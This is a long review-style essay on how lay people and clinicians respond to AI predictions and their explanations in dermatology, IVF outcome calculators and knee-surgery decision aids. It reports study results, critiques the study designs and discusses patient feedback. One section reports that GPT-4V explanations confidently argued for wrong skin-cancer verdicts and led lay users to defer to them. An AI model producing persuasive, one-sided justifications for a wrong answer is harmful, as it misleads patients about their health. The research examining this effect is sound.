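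On average, lay people classified 69.7% of photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI. If they had always copied the AI, they would have classified 83% correctly. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI also seemed to narrow the accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin, from about 3 points to under 2.

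| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice from the AI lowered people's accuracy more than correct advice raised it, but this doesn't mean that they preferred wrong advice. They were already right about 70% of the photographs, so there were more correct answers to change than mistakes to fix.

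More importantly, the gains and losses grow together. An explanation that helped people catch the AI's mistakes would increase the gain and shrink the loss, and none of these did. The text made people defer to the AI, following it more often whether it was right or wrong. The journal version of the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, has the same gains and losses for the text, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

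The evidence that text is worse than the other versions is weaker than the table suggests. With only two wrong verdicts per person, neither the extra gain from text when the AI was right (4.8 points over the bare verdict) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (6.5 points) was statistically significant by itself. The difference between the two situations was significant. With text, people's accuracy changed by 34.5 points more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, compared with 23.2 points for the bare verdict. The interval for this 11.3-point difference is 1.0 to 21.6, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

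### What the text said when the AI was wrong

In one case, the AI labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Moles of this kind can be uneven, but the explanation presented a feature that was open to interpretation as a sign of cancer. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that weren't there, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

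A lay person can't easily notice this. They learned in the lesson that asymmetry is a warning sign, the text points to asymmetry, and when they look again they can see some. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry is normal.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness, though they agreed only moderately. When the AI was right and the explanations were poor, people who read the text still improved by about 9 points more than those who saw similar photographs, and by about 11 points more than those who saw heat maps. So people believed the text even when it was poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

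The instructions to GPT-4V may have made this worse. They were to be as short as possible, list only the criteria it was certain of, and say nothing else, which left no room for "the border is irregular, but that is common in harmless moles". Xu and colleagues accept that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. They also used only one draft of each explanation, from an early 2024 model. The results come from explanations that argue for one verdict, and might not hold for explanations that set out the evidence on both sides. Newer models could write better explanations and would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could also be more convincing.

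### When text is better than a bare prediction

The harm from text depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people rely on it as much as they did in this experiment, then:

change in accuracy = *a* × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

For the text, with *a* at 10 out of 12, this gives 11.2 − 3.5, or 7.7 points, the same as the average in the table. The text does better than the bare verdict when its extra gain outweighs its extra loss:

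4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*)

This is true when *a* is above about 58%, and the AI in the experiment was well above that. Any AI worth consulting would be too, because by the same formula people do better to ignore an AI that is right less than about 61% of the time with text, or 63% without. If all that matters is how many photographs people judge correctly, adding the text is an improvement whenever the AI is good enough to help them at all.

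That is a reasonable defence of text, but only of its average result. Text achieved that result by bringing people closer to copying the AI, and a person who wants to copy the AI doesn't need an explanation. The average also doesn't help people who get a wrong verdict, because they have no way of knowing it is wrong.

The calculation also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. To judge whether text is safe, we would need to know how often it leads people to abandon a correct suspicion of cancer, but the averages combine the two kinds of error.

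Half of the photographs in the experiment showed melanomas, but most moles that worry people are harmless. Suppose instead that 100 in every 10,000 photographs (an invented figure) show a melanoma, and that the AI is right about 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. It would flag 85 melanomas and 1,485 harmless moles, so only about 5% of the people it warned would have cancer. A language model that always argues for the AI's verdict would give the 1,485 people wrongly warned reasons to believe they had cancer, and would give reassuring reasons to the 15 people whose melanomas the AI had missed.

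The 58% depends on two uncertain differences, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. It would also change if people relied on the AI differently. Someone who had caught several of its mistakes might trust it less, but a patient who uses a tool once has no chance to catch several mistakes.

### Doctors and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses without a list of options, although the text box could complete the names of 445 skin diseases. The photographs showed conditions including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by about 21.5 percentage points.

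Clinicians gained 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and 17.7 points when it came with a text explanation. The 8.1-point gap was not statistically significant, with an interval running from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. Zewe writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages but may be due to chance. Specialists may benefit a little from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with a plain AI and 82.7% when it also explained its predictions, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

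When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians check the AI against what they already know, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits what happened in Trondheim, where clinicians compared an AI's predictions with their own reading of the videos.

But the arithmetic that made lay people look vulnerable also makes physicians look resistant to wrong advice. Such advice can reduce accuracy only by replacing a right answer, and the physicians had few right answers to lose. Suppose they switched to the AI's diagnosis in about 30% of the cases where they disagreed with it, roughly the rate needed to produce their overall improvement. If they switched just as often when the AI was wrong, their accuracy on those photographs would fall by only 3 or 4 points. With two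 or three wrong verdicts per physician, the study could easily miss a fall of that size. A count of how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis is needed to tell whether they really resisted it.

The physicians could also hedge because they gave three answers, whereas the lay people had only two options and had to side with the AI or against it. The share of physicians with the right diagnosis among their three answers rose by 43.5 points, about twice as much as the share whose first answer was right. They seem often to have kept their own idea first and listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

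The study can't show directly that physicians are less easily misled than lay people, because the two groups saw different photographs and judged different diseases. The text also differed, since GPT-4V was prompted to address a medical expert when it wrote for the physicians. The only indirect comparison comes from 320 medical students, who did the physicians' task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

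Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if all of their right answers were on photographs that the AI had also got right. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. This is reasonable evidence that expertise protects people against deferring to the AI. However, people who know more dermatology are more likely to get at least one difficult photograph right, and so avoid being counted as deferential, even if they consult the AI just as readily.

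The same problem exaggerates a finding about lay people that the researchers emphasise, though the finding may still be true. Deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the others, which suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But someone who ignored the AI and guessed would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong on both cases the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Poor performers will therefore fall into that group more often, whatever they think of the AI.

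None of the participants was judging their own skin. The lay people were recruited from Prolific and Facebook groups and had an average age of 33. They weren't told a patient's age or family history, or whether a mole had changed, which is one of the first things a worried person would notice. The participants most like patients were the lay people who said they had experience of skin disease. In one analysis, the share of deferential people was 13.5 percentage points higher in this group, but in another that also accounted for the order of the advice, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

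The data also have a minor flaw. The statistical tables for physicians include an estimate for people under 18, so at least one person's answers about their background must be wrong.

### Seeing the AI's advice first

Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's advice together with the photograph, before they had formed a view. The researchers then hid the advice and asked them to reconsider. Everyone had two attempts at each photograph, so extra time to think would not by itself explain any difference between the groups.

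Whether people judged before or after seeing the advice made almost no difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who judged first ended up half a point more accurate than those who saw the advice first, and physicians who judged first ended up 2 points less accurate. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Giving the advice first may have increased deference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 7 to 10 points higher when the advice came first, for all four versions of the advice. None of the four differences was statistically significant alone, but similar increases in four separate groups are more convincing than any one of them. Among physicians, the increase was largest for the text, at 19 points before adjustment and 12 after. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes this as particularly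 strong deference, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant and only about 40 physicians saw the text.

HospiMedica's report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone seems to describe this same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence about timing.

Deference can rise while accuracy stays the same because people who follow the AI more often lose a few right answers on the photographs it gets wrong and gain some on the others. The AI here was right five times out of six. With a less accurate AI, the order might matter more.

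### Why people preferred text in one study and followed its errors in the other

In the QCancer study, members of the public said they understood text best, and in the skin study, lay people followed wrong advice most when it came with text. One explanation for both is that sentences are easy to read, and people take this ease as a sign that they have understood the reasoning or that it is sound. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar. A heat map needs interpretation and comparing photographs takes effort, while a text looks like a complete account.

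But the texts were very different. The sentences about Joyce correctly reported the model's own scores, though a reader could easily misunderstand the percentages. The bullet points about moles came from a language model whose task was to justify a verdict. If people respond mainly to ease of reading, they will like both kinds of text and won't notice which kind they have. A developer who chose the explanation patients said they understood best would probably choose text, and the QCancer ratings would seem to support that choice. But those ratings could not have shown what happens when the prediction is wrong.

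The QCancer study didn't ask people to make decisions, and all of its predictions came from the real algorithm, with nothing to show whether they were right. The skin study recorded decisions but didn't test whether people knew what a heat map or a set of similar photographs meant. Nobody has yet taken one explanation and measured, in the same people, how well they feel they understand it, how well they do on a test of it, and how much they defer to the AI. Researchers could do this fairly easily by giving people the QCancer sentences, asking what the model would predict without a symptom, including some predictions that clash with the rest of the patient's description, and seeing who notices the clash.

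Medically trained people seem less drawn to text than lay people in both studies. The QCancer students rated a chart as highly as sentences, and the physicians in the skin study gained no more from text than from the verdict alone. Neither result is strong, and the students also preferred text to SHAP charts. This evidence doesn't yet justify giving charts to clinicians and sentences to patients.

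### Ideas for making explanations safer for lay people

Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public could show similar photographs instead of text, because people have to compare the photographs for themselves. Their results give this only modest support. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar photographs lost 17.0 points, less than with text but more than with a heat map or no explanation. The study's design may partly explain this. All three photographs had the diagnosis that the AI had given, so a person whose harmless mole the AI called melanoma saw three melanomas. Showing the closest melanomas and the closest harmless moles side by side would give people a real comparison, but the study didn't test this.

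They also suggest showing the AI's uncertainty about each case. In the simplest version, people saw the AI's confidence next to its verdict, and they still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong. A confidence figure can protect people only if it is usually lower when the AI is wrong and people know how to respond to a low one. Plain words might work better than a number. Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that a health AI should sometimes say, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." The risk communication experiments hardly studied whether showing uncertainty makes people trust a prediction less.

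Another idea is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Zewe describes a version in which the AI then points out other possible conditions instead of defending one. This seems sensible for doctors and adds little work. It is less obviously useful for a lay person who has no idea what the mark on their arm is, because their first guess may be worthless. In the experiment, lay people who judged first still lost 21.1 points when the AI was wrong and the text supported its answer.

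Xu and colleagues would also like tools to adapt to people who defer too much, for example by asking how confident they are before they finalise an answer, or by arranging a second human opinion when the AI has changed their mind. The researchers could identify these people because they knew which verdicts were wrong. That information isn't available when a tool is in use, so the tool would have to rely on a rougher sign, such as how often someone changes their answer to match the AI's.

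The proposal that best suits patients is probably to stop treating the AI's output as a diagnosis. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people should arrive at the clinic with what they noticed, what remains uncertain and the questions they want to ask. The lay participants in the experiment had to choose between melanoma and mole, but someone at home can also show the spot to a doctor.

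## Records and interviews from patients who used prediction tools

Most lay people in the experiments so far judged an invented case or a stranger's. People who enter their own details into a public calculator have more at stake, and some leave comments afterwards. The best-documented example is OPIS (Outcome Prediction in Subfertility), a free website that the University of Aberdeen launched in 2016. It estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and place an embryo in her womb.

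### How OPIS works

McLernon, Steyerberg and colleagues (2016) built the model in *Predicting the chances of a live birth after one or more complete cycles* from the UK's national register of fertility treatments, using the records of 113,873 women who started IVF between 1999 and 2008 with their own eggs and their partner's sperm. Before treatment starts, the model uses the woman's age, how long the couple have been trying, whether they have had a pregnancy before, the year, and whether they will have standard IVF or ICSI, in which the laboratory injects a single sperm into each egg. It also uses four diagnoses: damaged fallopian tubes, a problem with the man's fertility, failure to ovulate, and unexplained infertility.

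The result is a graph of the chance of having a baby over one to six complete cycles. A complete cycle is one course of hormones to produce eggs, plus every transfer of a fresh or frozen embryo made from those eggs.

Age accounts for 85% of the variation that the IVF model's inputs explain, but all the inputs together explain only about 8% of the variation in who has a baby. The model's c statistic is 0.73, which McLernon and colleagues believe is the highest for any IVF model. Patients who suspect that the model is missing something are therefore right, though they may be wrong about what it is missing.

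No patients helped design the study. The University of Aberdeen now describes the original calculator as a scientific tool that was not designed with patients in mind, although more than 2,500 people a month were using it.

### Feedback from OPIS users

OPIS users can fill in a short feedback form. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) analysed 62 forms that 48 patients and 14 health professionals sent in between May 2020 and October 2024. Two of the model's developers, including McLernon, worked on the study.

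| Share who answered favourably | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool was user-friendly | 91% | 92% |
| Entering the data was user-friendly | 89% | 77% |
| Presentation of the results was user-friendly | 85% | 100% |
| Understood the results | 78% | 100% |

The last row shows only whether people felt they understood the results, since the form didn't test their understanding. The professionals' 100% is also uncertain because it comes from only 14 people. If 1 in 10 professionals had trouble with the results, a group of 14 would include none of them almost a quarter of the time.

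The people who replied may not be typical either, because someone who gave up in confusion may not have stayed to fill in a form. About 4,000 people a month were visiting the site when the University of Aberdeen added the form. At 2,500 to 4,000 visitors a month, the 62 forms amount to roughly one for every 2,000 to 3,500 visits.

OPIS followed some of the standard advice on presenting probabilities. Sivaprasad and Reiter reproduce a result for a 34-year-old woman after her first embryo transfer, which gives her chance of having a baby as 35.04%, explains that about 35 out of 100 couples would have one, and includes a graph. A risk communication researcher would find little to object to apart from the two decimal places, yet more than a fifth of patients said they didn't understand their results.

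The graph didn't display properly on some phones, and users couldn't easily see which options they had selected. Many also misunderstood the word "cycle", although the site defined it. One person in the later survey took it to mean one egg collection and a single embryo transfer.

### A survey of 11 people and four interviews

Sivaprasad and colleagues then recruited people through fertility support groups in the UK. Thirteen took an online survey, and the researchers excluded two who had no experience of IVF. The other 11 looked at the OPIS graph for an invented patient called Anna and said whether they understood it ("yes", "no" or "partially"). They also answered three questions about it, such as what Anna's chance was after six cycles.

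On a scale from 0 to 1, felt understanding averaged 0.86 and tested comprehension averaged 0.76. The group is far too small to show that people overrated their understanding, although it looks that way. If one person had said "no" instead of "yes", the 0.86 would have fallen to about 0.77. The two scales also aren't equivalent, because there is no reason why saying "partially" should count the same as getting half the questions right.

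People who felt they understood the graph better tended to do slightly worse on the questions (a correlation of −0.4), though with 11 people this could easily be chance. They also tended to have more trust, and this correlation was stronger (0.75). All 11 had degrees, and eight had a master's or a PhD, but five scored low or below average on a short numeracy test, so developers shouldn't assume that educated users can handle probabilities.

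The survey also compared the questions people asked in their own words with those they chose from a list. Eight of the 11 ticked a question about the model's accuracy or data, but only one person had raised accuracy unprompted. Six ticked a question about how the model reaches its predictions, which nobody had asked about. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that lay people struggle to put such concerns into technical terms and may ask a related question instead. They may be right, but people shown a list of sensible questions will also tick some that had never worried them.

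Four of the 11 took part in longer interviews. Nobody wondered how well the tool worked for other people until the interviewer brought it up.

### Why the chance rises with each cycle

One participant asked, "Why the percentage chance is higher after each cycle?" The question is reasonable, because IVF becomes less likely to work with each failed attempt.

Here is an illustration using McLernon and colleagues' figures for a 30-year-old woman with two years of unexplained infertility. Her chance in the first complete cycle is 46%. In the model, the odds of success are 21% lower in the second cycle than in the first, and 34% lower in the third. This works out at chances of about 40% and 36%. Now imagine 1,000 couples like hers who all keep trying:

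| Complete cycle | Couples still trying | Chance in this cycle | Couples who have a baby | Total with a baby so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 46% | 460 | 460 |
| Second | 540 | 40% | 217 | 677 |
| Third | 323 | 36% | 116 | 793 |

Each new cycle adds fewer births, but the total keeps rising because it includes everyone who has already had a baby. McLernon and colleagues give a total of 79% for three cycles.

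A patient could easily take this to mean that the third attempt has a 79% chance of working. The chance is 36% for a couple whose first two cycles have failed, and they may be about to spend thousands of pounds. The survey couldn't have revealed this mistake, because someone who makes it still reads the right number off the graph. A better question would be, "Anna's first two cycles have failed. What is her chance in the third?"

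The graph also assumes that nobody stops treatment early. In the records used to build OPIS, 31% of the women stopped after one unsuccessful cycle, and only 43% had a baby within six cycles. The model gives couples who stop the same chance of having a baby as similar couples who continue, although McLernon and colleagues acknowledge that most stop because their chances are lower.

Estimated success rates depend heavily on what is assumed about women who stop treatment. Paul, Deans and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative live birth rates in women with endometriosis undergoing ART treatment*, followed 79,318 women in Australia and New Zealand. For the women without endometriosis, the estimated chance of having a baby within six cycles was 57% assuming those who stopped would never have succeeded, and 77% assuming they would have done as well as those who continued. Patients looking at the OPIS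 graph should know that it shows the chance for people who continue treatment.

The graph is even harder to read for patients who misunderstand the word "cycle". One participant had been through seven embryo transfers and kept hearing about success rates such as 83%. Seven transfers can come from only two or three complete cycles, so a person who counts each transfer as a cycle will look at the wrong part of the graph.

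### Questions about conditions the model leaves out

Apart from display problems, the comments most often raised a question that Sivaprasad and colleagues label "Feature why not considered". Patients saw that OPIS didn't ask about a condition they had and thought was important, and they wanted to know whether they could still believe the result. They asked about endometriosis, polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), obesity, smoking, sperm quality and previous pregnancy complications. The comments come from only 22 patients, and people with an unusual history probably had more reason to write, but the same question also came up in the survey and interviews.

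Feature attribution can't answer questions about a condition that isn't an input, because it scores only inputs. The heart-disease tree similarly left out family history, but here real patients noticed the gap.

Sivaprasad and colleagues propose four possible answers. The endometriosis and contraceptive examples in the table are theirs.

| Why the factor is missing | Example | What a patient can conclude |
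|---|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it didn't improve the predictions | Endometriosis | On average it adds little to the other inputs |
| Earlier research had found it unimportant | Past use of the contraceptive pill | It can probably be ignored |
| It matters, but the developers had too little data on it | Body mass index | The figure may be too high or too low |
| Nobody knew its effect when the developers built the model | A treatment that clinics adopted after 2008 | The figure may be out of date |

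*Patients want to know what information an AI model considers* (Reiter, 2025) gives a slightly different list, in which the last reason is that the world has changed since the developers built the model. Reiter would want to know whether a model had properly considered any unusual circumstances and whether it was out of date, and thinks both matter more than how it made the prediction.

One patient complained that OPIS left out PCOS. But PCOS often stops women ovulating, and failure to ovulate is one of its inputs, so OPIS may already partly account for her condition.

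Another woman, who was having IVF because she was in a lesbian relationship, pointed out that the question about how long she had been trying made no sense for her. McLernon and colleagues left out everyone who used donor sperm, so the model wasn't built for her. Reiter treats her case as one where society has changed, but the exclusion explains the problem more directly. No explanation of her percentage would help, and OPIS should have told her before she entered anything that the model wasn't built for her.

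### A reply to a patient with severe endometriosis

In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. One OPIS user wrote that she had the highest stage of the disease, with cysts, and assumed that "I shouldn't be relying on the calculator" because her chance would be lower.

The model's developers, McLernon and colleagues, had data on 7,590 women with endometriosis. The diagnosis alone was linked to the chance of a birth, but it dropped out of the model once they allowed for age and the other inputs. Their list of characteristics doesn't include severity, so the finding is about women with endometriosis in general and doesn't answer her question about severe endometriosis.

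Results in other research also depend on how the researchers define the disease. *The Effect of Endometriosis on In Vitro Fertilization Outcomes* (2024) pools 15 studies and finds no significant difference in live births, but the studies' results vary widely. In Paul and colleagues' data, women whose only diagnosis was endometriosis were 6% more likely to have a baby than women with other causes of infertility, while women who also had another diagnosis were 5% less likely.

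The 6% probably makes outcomes for women with endometriosis look better than they are, because Paul and colleagues put a woman in the "endometriosis only" group if she never received another diagnosis during treatment, and a woman who succeeds in her first cycle has less time to receive one.

Studies that looked for more serious disease are less encouraging. Alson, Stenqvist and Sladkevicius (*Cumulative live birth rates under three consecutive IVF/ICSI treatment cycles are reduced*, 2025) scanned 1,035 women at a Swedish hospital before treatment. Within three cycles, 53% of those with visible endometriosis or adenomyosis (a related disease in the wall of the womb) had a baby, compared with 69% of the others. *Clinical challenges and therapeutic strategies in women with endometriosis, deep infiltrating endometriosis* (2026) describes a study in which live births were 12% lower, but only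 among women in the two most advanced stages.

An honest reply to the OPIS user might therefore be:

> The calculator doesn't ask about endometriosis because the diagnosis didn't make predictions more accurate once the researchers knew a woman's age and other details. But they didn't account for how severe it was, and some studies of more serious endometriosis have found lower success rates. At one Swedish hospital, 53 out of 100 women with endometriosis or a related disease that showed up on a scan had a baby within three rounds of IVF, compared with 69 out of 100 other women. Your chance may be lower than the figure you saw, but we can't tell you by how much. It's worth asking your specialist, who can look at your scans.

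This reply gives her the likely direction of the error without inventing a corrected figure. Subtracting the Swedish difference from her OPIS result would be a mistake, because the OPIS figure is an average that already includes some women with endometriosis. The Swedish women also had to be non-smokers under 40 with a BMI no higher than about 30 to qualify for treatment. Ignoring OPIS altogether would also be a mistake, because most of its information about her chance comes from her age. Nobody has tested whether patients would understand a reply like this.

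### The planned chatbot and the new OPIS

Writing such a reply by hand for every condition would take a lot of work. In 2025, Sivaprasad and colleagues announced that they were building a system to explain OPIS through conversation. Reiter describes the design as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents the developers have chosen and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. The documents would cover most questions about why the prediction model includes or leaves out a factor.

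All four interviewees knew about chatbots. Two liked the idea, and one thought it could help people in the UK who wait a long time to see a fertility specialist. Another, who had used chatbots a good deal, was frustrated when they didn't give personal answers and wanted the system to understand the abbreviations patients use. Others worried about privacy.

Using approved documents should reduce invented answers, but it won't help if the documents are incomplete. If the only document about endometriosis records that including it didn't improve the predictions, the chatbot will give the woman with stage-four disease a fluent but misleading answer. The skin cancer experiment suggests that she would probably believe it. Reiter expected an evaluation later in 2025, but none seems to have appeared.

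The university relaunched OPIS in 2026. Its students redesigned the site using the feedback forms and sessions in which people thought aloud while using it. The researchers also updated the model with data on treatments from 2010 to 2017. The site now guides people to one of three calculators, depending on whether they have not started IVF, have had their first embryo transfer, or are about to begin a second complete cycle. The third calculator should help couples who would otherwise misread the rising graph after a failed cycle.

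The new site's general information is less useful to people with a condition that the model leaves out. The University of Aberdeen's old page warned that other characteristics might raise or lower a person's chance, and advised anyone who was concerned to consult their clinician. Its new page, *About OPIS Calculator*, warns that the calculator is no substitute for a specialist's advice and that its predictions, based on historical data, may not be accurate for an individual. The new page no longer mentions characteristics that the tool doesn't measure, and neither page names any specific ones.

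The front page of the University of Aberdeen's *OPIS Calculator* states that the tool uses data from all IVF cycles in the UK between 1999 and 2017. A woman using donor sperm would reasonably think this included people like her, but the original model did not include them.

### What patients want to see

People who visit OPIS choose to look up their chance, but a hospital's model can produce a number that the patient never asked for. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States how such a tool should work. They interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth, eight health professionals, and either eight or ten AI developers (the paper gives both numbers).

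Benda and colleagues used the example of a model that predicts a pregnant woman's risk of depression after the birth. They showed patients and professionals a mock-up of its output, so the patients were describing how they would feel about a score rather than reacting to their own. They also don't report how many people held each view.

Some patients wanted to see a prediction before their appointment, and others wanted someone there to explain it. They may not get to choose, because American law requires health organisations to give patients their electronic records without delay, and a score could arrive before anyone has discussed it with them. One patient said she would assume that a score in her online record was accurate for her. Patients may therefore trust a score posted there without explanation more than they should.

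Patients generally wanted to see all the factors behind the score, including those they couldn't change, and whether each raised or lowered the risk. In the studies Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, hospital staff often cared most about factors they could act on. A patient who sees only those factors may think her habits account for her whole risk.

Patients may also not understand the names of the factors, because a model that uses hospital records inherits labels such as "thyroid preparations" and "hyperemesis". "Medicine for your thyroid" and "severe vomiting in pregnancy" would be clearer, and a developer has to write them only once.

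Benda and colleagues report that showing patients sensitive factors, such as weight and marital status, needs care but could start a useful conversation. A woman who reads that being single raises her risk of depression may take it as a criticism, or as a claim that marriage would protect her, which the model can't support. Hiding the factor would avoid offending her but leave her with an incomplete list, which most patients didn't want. It may be best for a clinician to explain this factor, since they can also ask whether she has help at home.

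Patients also had trouble with the scale. The tool recommended a mental health referral when the risk was above 30%. One patient assumed treatment would start at around 75 or 80 and asked what happened to the people in the middle. She also imagined getting a score of 100 and thinking, "oh i passed". Anyone used to school tests could make the same mistake, and a list of the factors behind the score wouldn't correct it. In an earlier survey of more than 500 pregnant women and new mothers, the same research group found that people trusted a specific number more than a phrase such as "above average", and preferred a number on a line to a number alone. Those results don't show whether people read the number correctly.

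### Who should explain the number

Most of the patients wanted a health professional to explain the prediction, but the professionals didn't always feel they had the time or training. One asked how long they would have to spend explaining each alert, and said that if patients can see a score, somebody has to interpret it for them. Developers didn't necessarily see this as their job either. One admitted that their research lacked patients' views, but doubted that developers should be the ones to ask for them.

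In *What do women undergoing in vitro fertilization (IVF) understand about their chance*, McMahon, Hammarberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed 217 women in Australia. Ninety per cent named a consultation with their doctor as a preferred source of information, but only 44% said that doctors had explained the chance of having a baby well.

The women also recalled what they had thought their chance of success was before their first cycle, and the researchers compared this with the result from an American IVF calculator. Only 27% had been within a fifth of the calculator's figure, and 54% had been too optimistic. Women who rated their doctor's or nurse's explanation higher were less likely to have overestimated, but the survey can't show that the explanation was the reason. Women with more realistic expectations may have been less disappointed and so remembered the explanation more favorably.

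Women in this survey who rated their own understanding higher were also less likely to overestimate, so self-rated understanding was some guide to accuracy. This is better evidence than the opposite pattern among the 11 OPIS participants, because the survey included 217 people.

A doctor also can't explain what the developers haven't written down. A GP asked about endometriosis and OPIS would have to read McLernon and colleagues' paper to learn that the researchers tested endometriosis as a factor and dropped it. Sending patients to their clinician works only if the clinician has an answer, so the list of missing factors and the reasons for leaving them out would help both patients and clinicians.

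### Emotional effects, and patients who would rather not know

All four people in the OPIS interviews talked about the emotional and financial strain of IVF. One participant said that figures are upsetting for people who believe they are on "the wrong side of the statistics". Someone whose IVF has failed several times despite a high published success rate may conclude that something is wrong with them, when the rate may be based on more cycles than they have had.

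In Benda and colleagues' interviews, patients' fears were often about what other people would do with their risk score. Patients worried that a high risk of depression could lead child protection services to take their baby away. Such fears can also make the predictions less accurate, because women who are afraid may hide their symptoms. A patient with this worry needs to know who will see her score and what they can do with it, which a list of risk factors doesn't show.

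Some patients in these interviews felt they had a right to see their risk and the reasons for it. Others were happy for their clinician to see it and make the decisions. One strongly disliked the idea, which seemed "so bizarre" to her that she would lose some trust. The feedback on OPIS can't represent people who would rather not know, because they don't visit the site.

Two studies of IVF patients measured whether hearing a personal prognosis caused anxiety. *The impact of providing couples with their IVF-prognosis* reported that people with a below-average prognosis lowered their expectations, and that the news might cause anxiety. In the trial that followed, *The impact of sharing personalized IVF-prognoses*, gynaecologists told couples their prognosis during the embryo transfer. A third of the women who were told had unrealistic expectations afterwards, compared with half of those who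 weren't, and the news did not make women anxious. Their male partners ignored the prognosis.

That trial measured expectations and anxiety around a single embryo transfer, so it can't show how someone feels months later, after several failures. It also tested a gynaecologist giving the number in person, not patients finding it alone on a website. A website could at least ask people whether they want to see the number before showing it, and tell them that it may be lower than they hope.

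## Trials that gave patients predictions or AI-written explanations

A couple who find OPIS on the web get a number and a graph and must work out for themselves what to do with them. Clinics can offer more support through patient decision aids, which also ask people what matters to them. Several research teams have run randomised trials of decision aids or consultations that include machine-learning predictions. Others have tested language models that rewrite doctors' notes and test results in plain language.

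### What decision aids achieve without AI

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024) pools 209 randomised trials, in which 107,698 adults faced 71 decisions about treatment or screening. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the chances of benefit and harm. The reviewers have high confidence in both results and moderate confidence that aids help people choose the option that fits their values. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decision.

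Usual care in these trials sometimes meant no information at all, so it is fairly easy for an AI aid to do better. Comparing the aid with good educational material is a harder and fairer test, because the case for AI depends on personal predictions improving on that material.

### Predicting the result of a knee replacement

The best-tested decision aid with AI predictions is for people with advanced knee osteoarthritis who are considering a knee replacement. About one in five people who have this operation don't improve enough for it to matter to them. The aid, made by the American company OM1, includes educational material with a short quiz, questions about the patient's preferences, and a personal report on their chances of improvement and serious complications after surgery. The model behind it was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had the operation.

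*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, at a clinic in Austin, Texas. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial there. It uses "digital twin" to mean the patient's simulated outcomes. In both trials, one group received the whole decision aid and the other received only the educational part.

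| | 2021: whole aid | 2021: education only | 2025: whole aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision process score (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Knee score at last follow-up (out of 100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The decision process score was the main outcome in both trials. It comes from five questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon offered a choice and how much they discussed the reasons for and against surgery. Each question is worth 20 points, so the 13-point gain in the 2025 trial (95% interval 5 to 20) amounts to less than one extra favourable answer per patient.

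This score describes the conversation, not what the patient learned from it. In the first trial, surgeons took patients in the aid group through the report during the consultation, so those patients were bound to remember more discussion of benefits and risks. The surgeons also knew which group each patient was in. The score also seems to vary a good deal for other reasons, since patients who got only the educational material in 2025 scored higher than those who got the full AI aid in 2021.

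Neither trial tested whether patients understood their predictions. The researchers left out the questionnaire's knowledge section. In 2021 they explained that both groups had received the same educational material, and in 2025 they added that the questions focused on surgery and would have taken patients too long to answer. But only one group received a prediction, and the researchers could have asked those patients what it meant.

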